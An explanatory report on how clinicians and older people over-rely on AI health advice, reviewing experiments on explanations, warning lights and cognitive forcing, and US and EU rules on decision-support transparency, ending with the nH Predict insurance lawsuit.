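Suppose an 81-year-old woman takes a heart tablet every morning from a kitchen drawer with a sensor. Last night she put today's tablet beside the kettle, and she took it at breakfast. At ten o'clock, her voice assistant tells her she has missed her tablet and should take it now. If she does, she will have taken a double dose. The table gives an example of each kind of explanation.

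| Source of the explanation | What she hears | What she can check | What she cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations | "You told me you take your tablet at breakfast." | Whether that is her routine | Whether she took it today |
| Sensor reading | "The drawer hasn't opened since yesterday." | Whether the sensor works, and whether she got the tablet from somewhere else | Whether she swallowed a tablet |
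| Inferred activity | "You went into the garden after breakfast, so you probably forgot your tablet." | Whether she went into the garden | That the warning depends on a drawer sensor |
| Confidence score | "I'm 92% confident that you missed your tablet." | Nothing | Why the figure is 92% |

The sensor reading is the most useful. If she remembers putting the tablet by the kettle, she can see at once why the assistant is wrong. Otherwise, the explanation could mislead her, because it is true and seems to support the warning.

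She would also hear the same explanation whether the warning was right or wrong. If, in 100 mornings, she forgets her tablet on 5 and takes it without opening the drawer on another 10, she will hear 15 warnings with identical explanations, and 10 of them will be wrong. The explanation by itself therefore gives her no reason to believe one warning more than another.

It can still help by leading her to better evidence, such as a pill box with a compartment for each day. The assistant could tell her that the drawer hasn't opened and ask her to check today's compartment before she takes anything.

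One couple in the interviews wanted something similar. The husband said his watch often misreads his heart rate when he sweats, and he asked about the robot, Rosey, "Will she know when she's wrong?" The couple suggested that Rosey could mention the watch's earlier faults and ask whether he felt all right. He would then know that the heart rate reading might be wrong, and could compare it with how he felt.

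### Does a better-liked explanation protect anyone?

The Robin experiment also compared kind, polite explanations from the assistant with blunt ones that contained the same facts. Participants who heard the polite version reported more trust in Robin and more willingness to rely on it. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who heard the polite version would report more willingness to rely on Robin about two times in three.

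Politeness is no evidence that a warning is right, so this result is a reason for caution. However, Mathur and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison. Some participants called the blunt Robin "rude" or "snarky", so bluntness may have lowered ratings more than politeness raised them. The researchers also measured reliance with a questionnaire, and people might act differently when a real assistant tells them to take a tablet.

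They recommend warm explanations for older people. Warmth would probably make an assistant more pleasant to live with, but it could also make people more willing to accept its mistakes. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier interview study that overly friendly or confident wording may hide uncertainty and discourage critical thinking.

Appearance can also affect behaviour. In an experiment by Pak and colleagues, people depended more on a decision aid that gave advice about diabetes when it had humanlike features. A news report, *Humanlike features in automated decision tools build trust* (2012), gives a picture of a doctor as an example of such a feature. A picture doesn't explain the advice, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people judge it.

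Very few experiments seem to have given older people wrong health advice, with and without an explanation, and counted how often they followed it. Ho's medication experiment counted this kind of error, but it varied how reliable the reminders were and did not compare explanations.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested how 74 older and 56 younger adults responded to a language model's counterarguments about moral dilemmas. The older group tended to reverse their judgements more often, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The two groups reported similar trust in AI, so a trust questionnaire would not have predicted this possible difference. Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so people who changed their minds had not necessarily made a mistake.

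In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study that was not specifically about older people, participants who saw the most detailed version of the advice rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8% for those who saw only an overall recommendation. They did follow more of the right advice, 77.4% compared with 67.8%. Older people might respond differently, and Yarza Navarro-Schär considers it an open question whether they need different help in matching their trust to a system's performance.

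Researchers could easily test this directly. They could give older people a simulated course of medicines, a pill box and an assistant that is sometimes wrong, vary only the explanations, and count the double doses.

### Memory loss, poor sight and poor hearing

Someone with memory loss may be unable to check an explanation that refers to a past conversation. If Rosey reminds a man to stretch because he said yesterday that he was sore, he has to remember the conversation to know whether that is true. (He can at least tell whether he is sore now.)

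Yet some participants liked these explanations because they could make up for forgetting. One person with mild cognitive impairment hoped Rosey would remember small things about the couple if they no longer could. A woman thought that hearing what she and her husband had agreed might help someone with Alzheimer's disease remember. But language models sometimes generate false information, and a person who can't remember a conversation might believe she had agreed to something she hadn't.

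Mathur and colleagues saw no strong differences in preferences that they could attribute to cognitive impairment. But they had not designed the study to find such differences, and the participants with impairment were at an early stage. The results provide little evidence about people with dementia, who may find it much harder to check an explanation.

With a pill box, a person has less to remember, but she has to be able to see whether a compartment is empty. If her sight is poor, raised markings might help her find the right day's compartment and feel for the tablet. Printed explanations would be little use to her, but someone with poor hearing might need them.

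In the Robin experiment, the researchers slowed the speech by 10% because older people find fast speech harder to understand. They didn't slow it further because very slow speech can sound patronising. They also displayed each message as text so participants could read it after the sound had stopped. Love's team had trouble setting their robot's voice to a suitable volume.

Many interviewees wanted a brief reason first and the chance to ask for more. This could suit people who struggle to follow a long spoken message, and a follow-up question might expose a mistake. But Mathur and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which people relied too much on explanations given in conversation.

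None of these studies tested how well people with poor sight or hearing could use an explanation to check advice. The researchers chose interviewees who were comfortable reading storyboards and recruited participants for the Robin experiment through an online survey platform. Both methods probably left out some of the people who would find checking hardest.

### When a relative or care worker checks

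Several couples wanted to use the explanations to keep an eye on each other. One woman said she would not need to hover over her husband if Rosey told her at the end of the day that it had reminded him to eat twice and suggested a break when his heart rate rose. Others wanted their adult children to see the explanations.

In the heart tablet example, a husband who saw his wife swallow the tablet could correct the assistant immediately. A daughter in another city would know only that the drawer had stayed shut. She could phone, but if her mother didn't remember taking the tablet, the daughter would need someone to look in the pill box. A care worker who visits later could look, but by then the mother might already have taken a second dose.

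Relatives also depend on what the system detects. If the woman opens the drawer and takes out the wrong tablet, the sensor will record a normal morning and the daughter may get no warning. The woman who wanted daily summaries said they would give her "mental peace" because Rosey would flag anything wrong. If the summaries led her to check on her husband less often, she could miss problems that Rosey failed to detect.

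*Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*, a systematic review, found that older people often relied on their carers to understand the technology for them. Some carers worried about leaving an older person alone with it. But a relative or care worker may know no more than the older person about the right dose of a medicine. None of the studies here measured how often carers catch a system's mistakes.

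A relative who suspects the advice is wrong may still fail to persuade the person who received it. In the Florida lawsuit that Yarza Navarro-Schär describes, the pastor alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his decision to stay at home while people around him urged him to go to hospital.

Sharing explanations also reduces privacy, because a message about a missed meal or an unopened drawer reveals how someone spends her day. Mathur and colleagues suggest letting older people choose which explanations to share, with whom and in how much detail. A woman might reasonably keep her medicines private from her son, but he would then be less able to notice when the assistant gave her wrong advice about them.

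## What else makes people check the advice?

Warnings about doubtful advice have the most encouraging result among measures tested on physicians. In a 2026 trial, physicians who saw an AI's accuracy and a coloured warning light gave better answers than those who saw only its advice. However, such a light may miss errors that language models share. Making people answer before they see the advice reduced over-reliance in an online experiment about food, but didn't help physicians listening to heart sounds.

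### A traffic light for a chatbot's advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) follows up the team's earlier trial, in which physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. This time, 72 physicians with AI training judged six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

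Some of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw two warnings. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, included to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light.

The rating came from three language models, listed in Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each rated its confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

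Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning, including the final diagnosis and next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in. Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This difference is a little over half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

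The score covers all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, it was about 15 points per case. But the lights may also have led physicians to use the right advice more often, which would raise the score even if they caught no more errors.

The trial tested both warnings together, so it can't show which one worked. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so a hospital that displayed it without the light might get much less benefit, or none.

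A red light would also mark a real error less often in practice than in the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. In the trial, four out of five red lights would have marked a real error. But if a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, 1,000 recommendations produce 40 red lights for wrong advice and 190 for right advice, so only about one in six marks an error. Physicians might soon learn to ignore the red lights.

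### When the other models make the same mistake

In the trial, the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the models that rated the recommendations had not made those mistakes. In practice, ChatGPT would be wrong because it had misjudged the case, and GPT-5.1 would then be rating its own answer. The other two models might misjudge the case in the same way.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models share more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

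Averaging the models' confidence can also hide one model's low confidence in a wrong recommendation. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and two of the three models are 95% confident in a wrong recommendation. The light turns red only if the third model's confidence is below 50%, bringing the average below 80%. If all three are completely confident, the light is green, and a physician who had doubts may dismiss them.

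One alternative is to base the colour on the lowest rating. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so at least one will often disagree with wrong advice. But the more models a system consults, the more often one of them will give correct advice a low rating and cause a false alarm.

### Making people think first

Warnings give people information about how far to trust the advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes both this approach and another, which is to get people to consider the evidence for themselves. Cognitive forcing functions do this by interrupting quick decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause to reconsider a diagnosis.

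*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with reasons. In a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the wrong one.

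In one version, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they gave their own answer first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. The researchers compared these three versions with others that showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and with no AI. The table shows what people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

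| Choice when the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse than those without AI. The three versions did not differ significantly. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, forcing raised the share of right answers from 3% to 9%, but the fall in over-reliance was no longer significant.

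Forcing also did not make people more accurate overall. Across all cases, they chose the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, a rough estimate is that accuracy when the advice was right fell from about 72% without forcing to 67% with it. This suggests that forcing made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

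Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people disliked the versions that helped them most. The evidence is mainly correlational. People who liked and trusted a version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The average ratings show less dislike. People found forcing more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't find the task harder and were not significantly less willing to use the system.

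The researchers also checked whether the effect of forcing depended on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. On the full task, only people with a high need for cognition benefited significantly. When choosing what to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the high-need group and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

### Physicians who answered first and still gave way

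Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested one form of forcing on 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants, chosen at random, answered before they saw the AI's classification and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the classification first.

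The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then made it fail gradually. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last group. For that last group, the image on the screen also came from a different recording.

Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten sounds, participants who answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's classification first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong on these sounds, so the first group followed its errors about 48% of the time and the second about 35%. The 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is weak evidence that answering first reduced accuracy.

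The participants who answered first did not get significantly worse at the task. Once the AI became unreliable, their unaided answers were more accurate than their final ones, so they were giving up right answers. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 had noticed.

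Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI. If so, displaying a tool's accuracy, as Qazi's trial did, could backfire when the tool later performs worse than it did in testing.

The two experiments may have had different results because the AI's advice was easier to check in one than in the other. Someone who had already picked out the rice in a photograph could see that the AI's list of ingredients didn't include it. The heart-sound AI gave only a classification, so a physician who disagreed could only listen again to a sound she was already unsure about. This explanation fits the argument that people catch errors when checking is easy, but nobody has tested it by giving both groups the same task.

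Other evidence also suggests that forcing is unreliable in medicine. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forms of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In Xu's dermatology experiments, final accuracy was about the same whether people answered before or after seeing the advice.

Having people give their own answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't guarantee that they will recheck the evidence either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms and then saw an AI's assessment. Some changed their grade because the AI had highlighted something they had missed, while others did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason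 was trust in the AI.

Interruptions can also increase reliance on AI if they make its advice harder to reject than to accept. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists extra clicks as a way to slow people down and reduce reliance. But in computer simulations for *SimClinician* (2025), requiring an extra click to override the AI sharply increased acceptance of its recommendations. The simulations assumed that small obstacles discourage people, so the result illustrates the risk but doesn't prove it. Hospital software creates the same kind of obstacle when it requires a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

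### Giving people something to check against

Solomon's experiment with chest X-rays tested 2-factor retrieval, which shows physicians four confirmed examples of the disease the AI has named. The name refers to two safeguards. The AI has to find suitable examples, and the physician has to see that the patient's X-ray resembles them.

The examples did not help physicians when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, physicians were right 69% of the time with the examples, 65% with a heat map, 64% with the diagnosis alone and 45% without AI. The differences between the three forms of AI advice could easily be due to chance. Each physician saw only about one wrong diagnosis per form of advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect.

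Solomon and colleagues report that the examples were most useful to physicians who were unsure. About 30% of low-confidence answers were correct with the examples, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone. This could matter because unsure clinicians are more likely to switch to a machine's answer. But the figures combine right and wrong advice, so they don't show that the examples kept anyone from accepting wrong advice.

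Examples of only one disease may encourage a physician to look for similarities. If the AI mistakes fluid around the lung for an enlarged heart, four pictures of enlarged hearts won't show her what else to consider. If the AI also showed examples of the most likely alternative, she could compare the two, but she would have more images to look at.

Links to sources also let people check the advice. In the anticoagulant case, a link to the dosing guideline would take the doctor to a table that lists kidney function, even if the AI had ignored it. A link helps much less when the error is about the patient rather than the drug, because no guideline contains her latest blood results.

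A link may also reassure people who never open it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that clickable sources affect how much people trust an AI, but this doesn't establish that the sources help people catch more errors. A useful trial would compare how often people followed wrong advice with and without links, and record who opened them.

### Should a system hold some explanations back?

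If people stop reading explanations that appear every time, a system could show them only when they are most needed. *Adjust for Trust* tested this by giving reasons against the AI's answer when people's trust was high. The researchers expected these objections to interrupt people as cognitive forcing does, and to work better than objections shown every time.

A system can also show part of an explanation and leave the user to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies of this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

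People could probably check the explanations in both tasks quickly, so leaving some out made checking harder. The result might be different for a fluent medical rationale that sounds equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong, because a shorter text would at least give the reader less to be persuaded by.

### Training and a second reader

Training people before they see the advice is meant to prepare them to doubt it. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of diagnosis in which forcing doctors to think carefully as they made a decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand. Qazi's trial of warnings also suggests that training leaves room for improvement, since everyone in the trial had already had some.

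In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, and then a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five became more accurate, 26 became less accurate, and the rest did not change.

Both the students who got worse and those who improved rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that it changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Every student heard the lecture, so the study can't show whether the lecture prevented some errors. It does show that a lecture is not enough to make students reliable judges of a chatbot's influence.

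Practice with deliberate errors might work better. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI's advice is sometimes deliberately wrong, so that clinicians experience being misled and learn to compare the advice with the patient in front of them. The paper doesn't test this. A trial would need to test clinicians on new kinds of error after the training, because they might learn to spot only the kinds they had practised on.

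Adding a second human reader makes no extra work for the first. If two readers each accept half of a tool's errors, and they work independently, only a quarter of the errors will get past both. But readers who see the same wrong suggestion are not independent, and they may find the same cases difficult. If they always accept the same errors, the second reader catches none that the first missed. The second reader should therefore work without seeing the AI's answer or the first reader's.

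Having a second person read every scan takes a lot of staff time, which hospitals often adopt AI to save. In the MASAI screening trial, for example, it would have used up much of the time that AI saved. Some hospitals may prefer to use the AI as the second reader. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports large gains among emergency specialists on subtle cases of collapsed lung, but warns that junior doctors can gain the most from correct alerts and also lose the most from wrong ones.

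### What could work on a ward or at home?

The last two columns of this table are judgements about what would be practical, because the experiments did not take place on working wards or in older people's homes.

| Measure | What it asks of the user | On a busy ward | For an older person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Notice the colour and check doubtful advice | Quick, if false alarms are rare | Useful only if she has a way to check |
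| Answering first | Form a view before seeing the advice | Suits a diagnosis better than an unexpected alert | Suits simple questions about her day |
| Enforced wait | Wait, and preferably think | Costly when advice is frequent | Bearable for a reminder, dangerous in an emergency |
| Confirmed examples | Compare them with the patient's image | Suits radiology | Could work with photographs of her tablets |
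| Links to sources | Open and read them | Easy to skip | Hard with a voice assistant or poor sight |
| Selective explanations | Rate her trust, or fill in missing reasons | Adds a task to each decision | May confuse her if explanations come and go |
| Training | Learn beforehand and remember it | Takes no time during a consultation | Difficult if her memory is poor |
| Second reader | Wait for another person | Practical for a few high-risk decisions | A pharmacist or relative could do it by phone |

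Time matters most on the ward. A 30-second wait before each of 40 recommendations would take 20 minutes of a shift, which a nurse might spend on something else. Answering before seeing the advice takes little extra time when a doctor has to make a diagnosis anyway. It happens automatically with drug alerts, which appear after the doctor has chosen the drug. But it isn't possible when a sepsis alert concerns a patient no one was worried about.

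A ward could use the quick measures to decide where to spend time on the slow ones. For instance, a high-risk prescription with a red light could go to a pharmacist, who would work out the dose without seeing the AI's recommendation. This would still miss any error that the rating models shared, so the pharmacist should also check a random sample of prescriptions with green lights.

An older person at home may have more time to check advice but fewer ways to do it. A red light could show the woman with the heart tablet that the advice is doubtful, but she would still have to decide whether to take the tablet. Her assistant could instead ask whether she has taken it, and only then mention the closed drawer. If her answer doesn't match the sensor reading, the assistant could connect her to a pharmacist, if one is available at that hour, without recommending a dose.

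## What explanations does the law require, and does the evidence support it?

American law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its advice. Experiments provide little evidence that clinicians who can do this will catch the software's errors. A separate American rule requiring developers to disclose details of their predictive tools ends in December 2026, and the European Union has postponed its main requirements until at least December 2027. The case for explanations is stronger when a patient wants to appeal against a decision, or when a hospital wants to find out what went wrong.

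### When is decision support exempt from device regulation?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software intended to help diagnose or treat disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed some decision support from the definition of a device. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
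- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion excludes any program that reads images, however good its explanations are. The systems that assess mammograms, chest X-rays and moles in many of the experiments on explanations would therefore count as devices. The exemption is meant for software such as drug-interaction alerts, or a tool that lists treatments for heart failure from clinical guidelines.

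The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways. In the FDA's view, software that warns of sepsis or a stroke is a device, partly because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the reasons for an urgent alert. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is also a device, although the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some products.

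The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software drew criticism for adding conditions that were arguably not in the Act, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The agency reissued the new guidance with a minor correction on 29 January.

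The new version is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers that software fails the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment, whereas software that gives a list of options can pass. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

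Clinicians may not be more careful with a list than with a single recommendation, even though a list seems to leave more to their judgement. In the few cases where the AI misled Spitzer's radiologists, they followed lists far more often than short answers. This result gives no reason to think that lists are safer, although the software would not have been exempt because it analysed scans.

### What does the clinician have to be able to see?

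The FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information, on the screen or in the product's labelling. The table applies them to the earlier example of a 79-year-old woman whose kidneys are too weak for the standard dose of an anticoagulant.

| Information the FDA recommends | What the doctor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The product's purpose, intended users and intended patients | Whether it is suitable for patients like hers |
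| The medical information it needs, and why | Whether it takes kidney function into account |
| How the developers built and tested it, in plain language | How well it performed, and in which patients |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | Whether it had her latest kidney result |

Only the information in the last row changes from one patient to the next. The rest can help a doctor decide how much to trust the product in general, but it is the same whether a particular recommendation is right or wrong.

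The FDA also gives examples of software that fails. One program analyses a patient's record, including the radiologist's report, to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and disclosed a summary of its performance. It fails because the doctor cannot see which information it considered, which variables most influenced its recommendation, or whether the developers tested it on separate data from a suitable range of patients.

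Another program ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. It fails because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient. The second omission probably matters more in practice. Suppose the software draws on 40 studies, and each takes 15 minutes to read. A doctor would need ten hours to read them all, but only half an hour if the software identified the two closest to her patient's case.

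The guidance would help with the anticoagulant. The FDA recommends that the information behind a recommendation include everything material, so a dosing tool that ignored kidney function would probably not qualify for the exemption. But exempt software does not need FDA approval before sale, so a developer can wrongly conclude that its product qualifies without the agency examining it.

### Does a chance to review the basis lead to fewer accepted errors?

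The Act's test depends on what the software is for, and a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians catch errors. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether people can use the information as intended, but it does not ask them to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice with and without that information. That comparison would show whether the exemption is safe.

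Khanna's experiment probably comes closest to testing an exempt product. In it, written explanations made medical students less accurate when the AI recommended the wrong drug. But the explanations contained much less than the FDA recommends. They didn't include a detailed account of how the AI had performed in testing, for example. Most of the students would also have known less than a practising doctor.

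More information about the AI's performance might have helped, but there is little evidence for this. Physicians in Qazi's second trial did better when they saw ChatGPT's accuracy together with a warning light. Participants in Schlicker's experiment, however, still followed many of the AI's errors even though they knew how accurate it had been in testing.

Having time to consider other information does not solve the problem either. The FDA sensibly excludes urgent decisions, because automation bias increases when people lack that time. But wrong advice still lowered physicians' scores in Qazi's first trial, where they had an average of over 12 minutes per case.

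The assumption behind the exemption is more reasonable for simple software. If an alert warns that two drugs interact and links to the official label for one of them, a doctor can confirm the warning in a minute. A statistical model that weighs 50 facts about a patient is much harder to check, even if the screen lists all 50. In Jabbour's trial, heat maps did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

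There is a good argument for exempting software that does little more than match a patient to a guideline. Doctors have always used textbooks and guidelines without FDA review, software that finds the relevant page may be safer than a doctor's memory, and costly regulation could keep it off the market. The argument is weaker for a tool that makes its own judgement, because there may be no page where the doctor can look up the answer.

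The fourth criterion would also make it hard to follow Khanna's proposal to show explanations only to less competent users, because skilled doctors could not review the software's advice without seeing the reasons for it. But the FDA allows developers to put the most important information first and provide the rest on request, so doctors need not read a long rationale every time.

### The end of the model card requirement

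US hospitals use certified record software so they can take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification standards. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 certified software with a predictive tool has had to make 31 facts about the tool available, including who built and paid for it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it.

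ONC calls this information a model card. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), requires that a limited group of users be able to read the card in plain language. For some items, the software must also indicate when no information is available. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

On 28 October 2026, ONC published a final rule, HTI-5, that removes both sets of duties from 28 December. It had proposed the change in December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's summary in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC's reasoning was based partly on developers' reports of little interest from most clinical users.

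Those reports came from the companies that had to produce the cards, but they are believable. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert has little reason to read about how the developer chose the training data, and the card would not help her decide about her patient.

The people who choose software for a hospital have much more use for the cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the proposal opposed dropping them, and that some named hospital safety, purchasing and governance teams as the cards' real readers. The American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

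Hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model without an independent evaluation. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists the process used for external validation among the facts on a model card. A hospital committee that found this entry blank could have asked for a local trial before turning on the alerts.

Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements, since many features that certification used to guarantee will now depend on negotiation. A large hospital group may get what it asks for, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably fewer people who could judge the answers.

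According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. But the FDA does not review exempt software. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians will use information about how a tool works, while ONC withdrew similar information partly because clinicians did not read it. The two positions are compatible only if exempt software gives clinicians something more useful than a model card. The FDA recommends including facts about the individual patient, which could be more useful, but it lets developers put much of the other information in labelling that few clinicians may open.

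### What will the European AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include many AI systems that are medical devices or parts of them, and systems for certain listed uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public health services.

Article 13 requires the company that provides the system to make it transparent enough for a hospital, or any other organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover its accuracy, limits and known risks and, where applicable, describe any features that can help explain an output. Article 13 does not require a reason for every recommendation.

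Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

Article 14 names the problem of over-reliance on AI, which goes further than assuming that transparency will solve it. But the mistakes of the trained physicians in Qazi's study suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. A company could do more to meet the article's purpose by testing its design on clinicians with some deliberately wrong outputs and reporting how many they accepted, though the article does not specifically require this.

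Article 86 gives a person the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about her based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the organisation must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the listed uses, and a system is not listed merely because it is a medical device. If a public authority used a listed system in refusing someone a health service, that person could have a right to an explanation. A patient whose doctor followed a wrong dose from a medical device would generally not have this right, although other laws might help.

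The main duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including medical devices. Until those dates, hospitals and patients cannot rely on Articles 13 and 14 to get information about most of these systems.

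### nH Predict and the end of a nursing-home stay

Medicare is the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many of them choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides their cover. nH Predict is an algorithm that compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home. It came from NaviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, whose insurance business is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans.

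In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the insurer used nH Predict to override doctors and end payment too early, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the algorithm's predictions. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family paid for his nursing-home care after the insurer stopped paying.

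Citing internal documents and interviews with former staff, the news site STAT reported the same month that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted 20-day stay, that is less than five hours either way. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

If the report is accurate, one of these case managers could have known that a prediction was wrong and still followed it to keep her job. This differs from the over-reliance of Khanna's students. A better explanation would not have helped her, because she was not free to act on it.

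In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether managers had pressed staff to follow the algorithm.

The families also allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because patients win about nine in ten appeals. The appeals don't establish that rate, because the families estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 refusals might include thousands of mistakes or very few, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

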